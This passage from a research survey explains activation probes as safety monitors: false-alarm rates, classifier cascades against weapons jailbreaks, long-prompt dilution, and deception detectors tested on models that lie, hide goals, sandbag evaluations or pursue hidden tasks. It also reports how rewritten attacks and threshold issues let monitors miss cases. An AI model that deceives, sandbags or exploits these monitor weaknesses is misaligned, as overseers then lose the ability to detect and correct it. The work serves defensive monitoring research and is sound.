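It is therefore usually better to try other labels, tokens and layers, or to combine several linear readouts, before moving to a more powerful probe. If those fail, a probe built around a specific hypothesis can be more informative than a general nonlinear one. For the small GRUs, the general nonlinear probe failed, but a probe that followed the same steps as the network worked. From its structure, the researchers could predict how the network stores symbols and test that prediction by changing one symbol at a time.

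No practical probe is guaranteed to find every feature that a network uses. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces the correct result in encrypted form, but someone without the key can't feasibly read it. Homomorphic encryption is generally too slow for many practical uses, and they suggest that the extra computation such formats require may be one reason networks tend to store information in simpler ones. They don't suggest that trained networks learn homomorphic encryption.

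## Probes as monitors, where reading is all that is needed

A monitor is a classifier that runs alongside a deployed model and flags requests or responses that may be harmful. It only has to predict a label correctly, so it can rely on a feature that the model's later layers don't use. For example, the code-security probes from the first section could be useful monitors, even though the models' own yes-or-no answers were no better than chance.

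A monitor must have a very low false-alarm rate, give scores that mean the same thing on new kinds of input, and use little computation. Probes add little computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

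### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 95% of harmful requests but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is about 105 false alarms for each true one. In general, if a share p of requests is harmful, r is the share of those that the probe catches and f is the share of harmless requests it flags, the number of false alarms per true one is

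(1 − p)f / (pr)

Catching every harmful request would only reduce the number of false alarms per true alarm from 105 to 100. To reduce it to one, the probe would have to flag fewer than one in 10,000 harmless requests. Yet the probe is very good by the usual measure, AUROC, which would be about 0.998 if the scores in both classes were normally distributed with the same spread.

One solution is a cascade, in which a slower and more accurate classifier checks whatever the probe flags. If the second classifier had the same error rates as the probe and made its mistakes independently, about 90 of the 100 harmful requests would remain flagged, along with about 100 harmless ones. But a harmless request that triggers the probe is probably harder than average for the second classifier too, so a cascade works best when the two make different mistakes.

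Cunningham and colleagues built a two-stage cascade to stop Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe on all layers scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. On about 7,000 jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), the probe's scores correlated less with this classifier's scores than another text classifier's scores did. Combining the probe with the classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone.

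The researchers ran the system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared about 99% of those requests, leaving 0.05% of all traffic flagged. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, at least four in five of the final flags would still be false alarms.

People paid to attack the system made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions, and none that worked on all eight. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the first version, which used no probe.

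### Combining scores over long text

A linear probe gives a score for each token, but a monitor has to make one decision about the whole text. Averaging the scores works badly if only a small part of a long text is harmful. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens that each score 10, and every other token scores −1. The average is 1.2 in a prompt of 500 tokens but −0.999 in a prompt of 900,000, where the attack barely changes the average.

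Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but causes more false alarms as the text gets longer. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt triggers the monitor 0.05% of the time at 500 tokens and 59% of the time at 900,000 tokens.

An attention probe learns which tokens to count most. It computes a relevance q and a score v for each token, and combines them as

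Σⱼ exp(qⱼ)vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ)

For the 100 attack tokens to get half of the total weight, their relevance must exceed that of the other tokens by about 1.4 in the short prompt and 9.1 in the long one. Training a probe only on short prompts does little to teach it such a large gap.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports these problems in probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and most were trained only on short prompts and conversations. For the long tests, the researchers combined short requests with large amounts of code, and the harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They set each threshold on separate validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

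| Method | Long attacks missed (%) | Long harmless prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1 | 0.7 |

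The window probe does well because text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute a harmful passage, and a single high-scoring token has less effect than if the probe used only the highest-scoring token. It almost matches the attention probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train as the same probe on short prompts. All the probes in the table except the two linear ones first pass each token's activation vector through a small nonlinear network.

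Changes other than longer text also caused errors. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories that hid the request, the window probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. This is evidence against Anthropic's suggestion that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its output, though the two companies tested different models and attacks.

The window probe had an average error of 2.64% across all nine test sets, compared with 2.04% for Flash, with false alarms on ordinary traffic again weighted most heavily. The probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run. A cascade that sent the 8% of prompts with intermediate probe scores to Flash had a lower error than either alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. Google used these findings to deploy probes in the public versions of Gemini.

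The best way to combine a probe's scores across tokens depends on how different the new texts are from the training texts. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by McKenzie and colleagues on detecting high-stakes conversations. Attention, softmax weighting and simple averaging all did better than using the highest score or the last token. Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes do very well when the test data resemble the training data.

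Anthropic's probe also has to score a response while the model is still writing it, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges, including their harmless openings. If two exchanges start the same way and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probability of harm towards 50% for the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues averaged scores over 16 tokens and weighted the loss at each position by the exponential of the averaged score. Positions that the probe rates as clearly harmless then barely count, so it can give the opening a low score without a large penalty, but confident false alarms count heavily. On the jailbreak data, each change reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best.

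When the system is running, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window:

new average = α × current score + (1 − α) × old average

where α is between 0 and 1. This requires storing only one number between tokens.

### Probes for deception

Deception is harder to detect than harmful requests because the same statement can be a lie from one model and true from another. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on pairs of examples in which they instructed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to be honest or deceptive. They then tested whether the probes could detect the model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. They reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of ordinary ones.

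*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, could reproduce this result only by copying what seems to be a mistake in the released code. A response's score is the average over its tokens, so the threshold should be the score that 1% of ordinary responses exceed. The code instead used the score that 1% of individual tokens exceed. Correcting the threshold, without changing the probe, reduced the share of deceptive responses caught on one of the test sets, which involved role-play, from 96% to 73.2%.

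Cooney and colleagues then tested lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to about a trillion parameters. When prompts told the models to lie, the detectors generally worked better on more capable models. The detectors worked much worse on 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. One type, for example, assumed the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender.

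The researchers compared the Apollo probe with their own, which reads the activations where the model answers yes or no to "did you lie?". These are the medians:

| Probe | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did you lie? | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was close to chance, but its AUROC shows that it still tended to give lies higher scores than honest answers. Much of the failure therefore came from the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary responses.

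The kind of lie also mattered. On the original models, with prompts describing the same secret about the user's gender, the Apollo probe was again close to chance, while the other probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85. The Apollo probe may have learned something specific to the lies in its training data. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used iterative nullspace projection to look for directions that distinguish deceptive arguments from honest ones. They found about 20 in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. With so many directions available, a probe trained on one kind of lie could easily rely on some that don't work for another.

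It is also hard to know whether the test examples are lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a model told to play a dishonest character may only be following instructions. They also discuss a model that learned to describe loan applicants of some nationalities more critically without mentioning nationality, so a monitor looking for bias missed it. A detector of strategic deception should flag this model only if it planned to deceive the monitor, but the model may just have picked up a habit that training rewarded.

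Cooney and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by keeping only lies where the model's written reasoning showed that it held the hidden belief. This favours detectors that read the reasoning, which partly explains why a language model that read it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, report much better results with more data and more complex probes. They collected 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, labelled by whether the model states something it believes to be false, and trained the probes on up to 152,980 of them. In most transcripts, the text before the statement reveals the truth. They tested the probes on AI agents completing a task for a user, sometimes with instructions to pursue a hidden second task. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and took the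 difference between the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". This removes the effect of anything in the transcript that raises both scores equally.

The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on one collection of tasks and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap was much larger at a false-alarm rate of 1%. On the largest Qwen model tested, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps from the first hidden action onwards than a monitor using the language model Kimi K3 did. The probes kept improving as the training data grew, up to the full dataset. Simple linear probes, averaged over several layers, were nearly as good as the complex ones on most large models, but on Kimi K3 their AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.98 for the best probe.

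A deployed monitor would have higher false-alarm rates than these, because the researchers set each threshold on the same harmless steps they used for testing. The rates are also per step. If false alarms were independent, a monitor with a 1% rate would flag 63% of honest 100-step tasks. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use.

They also tested eight models trained to hide a goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' collection. The AUROC was 0.904 to 0.997 for five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 for two that hid an assumption about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately did badly at maths. This is a clear improvement in ranking, but AUROC doesn't measure whether one threshold would work for every model.

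The eighth model steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denied doing so. With these customers, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials at a false-alarm rate of 2%. When the prompt said the user was on the free tier, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. The model may not represent the goal in that setting, in which case the denial arguably isn't a lie. But someone who examined the model only as a free user would miss the goal.

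### Whether SAE features make better probes

Most evidence suggests that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not improve probes, even though a probe that uses a few meaningful features could be less likely to rely on accidents of the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), and a team at Google DeepMind compared SAE features with ordinary methods on many tasks. Tillman and Mossing, in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (2025), summarise both studies as finding little or no benefit unless the probe uses max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest value across all the tokens.

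Tillman and Mossing at OpenAI found that max-pooled SAE features beat probes on the raw activations of a GPT-4o model in tasks such as detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers. But max-pooling worked just as well on the SAE's weighted sums before the step that sets most of them to zero. The benefit therefore seems to come from looking for many specific directions across the whole text rather than from sparsity. An attention probe can do something similar without an SAE, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that attention probes helped too.

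Another method did better still when extra computation was available. Tillman and Mossing added a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text and trained a probe on the resulting activations. The probe needed fewer labelled examples, probably because the question makes the model compute the answer before the probe reads it. Deception probes that use follow-up questions may benefit in the same way.

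The Google DeepMind team found that SAE probes did clearly worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in new kinds of data, which led to an argument about what such tests measure. Marks replied that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that work better on new data, so the result didn't show that SAEs decompose activations badly. The team answered that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but such a large gap suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, or that the model has no single concept of harmful intent. Another commenter pointed out that an SAE loses some of the information in the activations, which puts its probes at a disadvantage.

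Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features, for example by removing gender features from a classifier that predicts profession. This needs no labelled data that separates gender from profession. However, deleting gendered words from the text also worked well in that case. For a monitor with plenty of labelled data, a probe on raw activations is the better default.

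### When use matters after all

Whether the model uses the feature may still affect how long a monitor keeps working. Suppose a probe reads both a feature that causes harmful behaviour and a by-product that accompanied it in the training data. On new data, the by-product may disappear or appear without the behaviour. Further training could also weaken the by-product without hurting the model's performance, whereas weakening the feature would change the behaviour.

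Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probes with the probabilities that the model assigned to admitting or denying a lie. For the eight models with hidden goals, the median AUROC was 0.913 for these probabilities and 0.908 for the best-studied probe. The model's output therefore depends on information about the lie in cases where a probe trained mostly on other kinds of lies also works. This is only indirect evidence that the model uses what the probe reads, because the probe and the output could be relying on different features.

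Cooney and colleagues' "did you lie?" probe reads the activations where the model is producing its answer. Its accuracy fell less than the Apollo probe's on models trained to lie, but both probes had the same AUROC on those models. The difference in accuracy could therefore come from the thresholds, so it isn't strong evidence that the "did you lie?" probe is better.

Some evidence counts against this. Differences of means usually steer better than logistic regression weights, which suggests that they are more closely connected to the model's behaviour. But in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' experiments, logistic regression was best at distinguishing deceptive responses from unrelated text. The SAE results also count against the general idea that restricting a probe to a few meaningful features makes it work better on new data, though nobody had shown that the model used those features.

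A probe can also fail on a feature that the model still uses. Training can rotate a feature vector, as in the earlier "yellow" example. If the next layer's weights change to match, the model still reads the feature but an old probe doesn't. Refitting the probe would correct for the rotation, but Cooney and colleagues fitted new probes to every model they had trained to lie and still saw a large drop in probe performance.

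A direct test would start with two equally accurate probes, only one of them along a direction whose removal changes the behaviour. Researchers would then train the model further, or switch to new kinds of text, and compare how much accuracy each probe loses. Until someone does this, the safest way to find out whether a monitor still works is to test it on newly labelled data after every change to the model, without changing its threshold.
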